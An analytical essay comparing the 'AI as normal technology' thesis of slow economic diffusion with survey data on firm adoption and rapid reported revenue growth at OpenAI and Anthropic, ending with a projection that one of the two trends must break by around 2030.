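The best-known rule about adoption comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare the spread of AI through the economy with that of electricity and the internet. They expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades. They had argued earlier that human extinction by AI has no suitable reference class, but they think there are good ones for its economic spread.

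They also offer a causal explanation, in addition to precedents. They argue that inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use them and reorganising firms around them are separate steps, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen. Laboratories may improve their models every few months, but a hospital still has to test a new system and work out who is responsible for its errors. On this view, faster progress in the laboratory does little to speed up the later steps.

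The electricity comparison is hard to test this early. Large productivity gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. Weak productivity growth today would fit both the comparison and a much faster spread of AI that had only just begun.

Surveys of firms do show how quickly the early stage is going. The US Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI, and the share that do rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, an August 2026 article by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50 percent after another four years and eight months. But new technologies more often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of using them grow at a steady rate. The odds rose from 18:82 to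 22:78, a factor of 1.28, and at that rate half of firms would use AI after about three years and four months. Both estimates are much shorter than 40 years, but a firm counts as a user even if it has changed very little.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, comes closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor predict. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) rose from 27 percent to 40 percent in a year. The share of respondents who reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. One would expect this if firms were buying the technology faster than they were reorganising around it. These are companies' own reports to a consultancy that advises them on AI, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effect.

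AI companies' revenue is the fact hardest to reconcile with a theory of slow adoption. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and in September 2026 Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that it was near $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. Forecasters who extrapolated from past growth have underestimated revenue too. Epoch AI and two other groups reviewed a survey that had asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025. One forecaster later wrote that they had expected the leading companies' combined revenue to rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion that year, but it reached about $30.5 billion. The starting figure may have been $6.4 billion, but even then revenue grew nearly fivefold, compared with the three- or fourfold growth the forecaster had heard was usual.

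AI revenue can grow fast for a time while diffusion stays slow, because heavy use by a few thousand software companies can raise revenue a great deal even if most firms barely use AI. If the reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenue of about $135 billion a year, a little over 0.1 percent of the world's output.

But the two rules cannot both hold for long. If that revenue tripled every year, it would reach about 1 percent of today's world output in two years and 9 percent in four. Customers would be unlikely to spend that much on a technology that had not yet changed how they work. So by around 2030, either revenue growth will have slowed sharply or AI will have spread much faster than electricity did.
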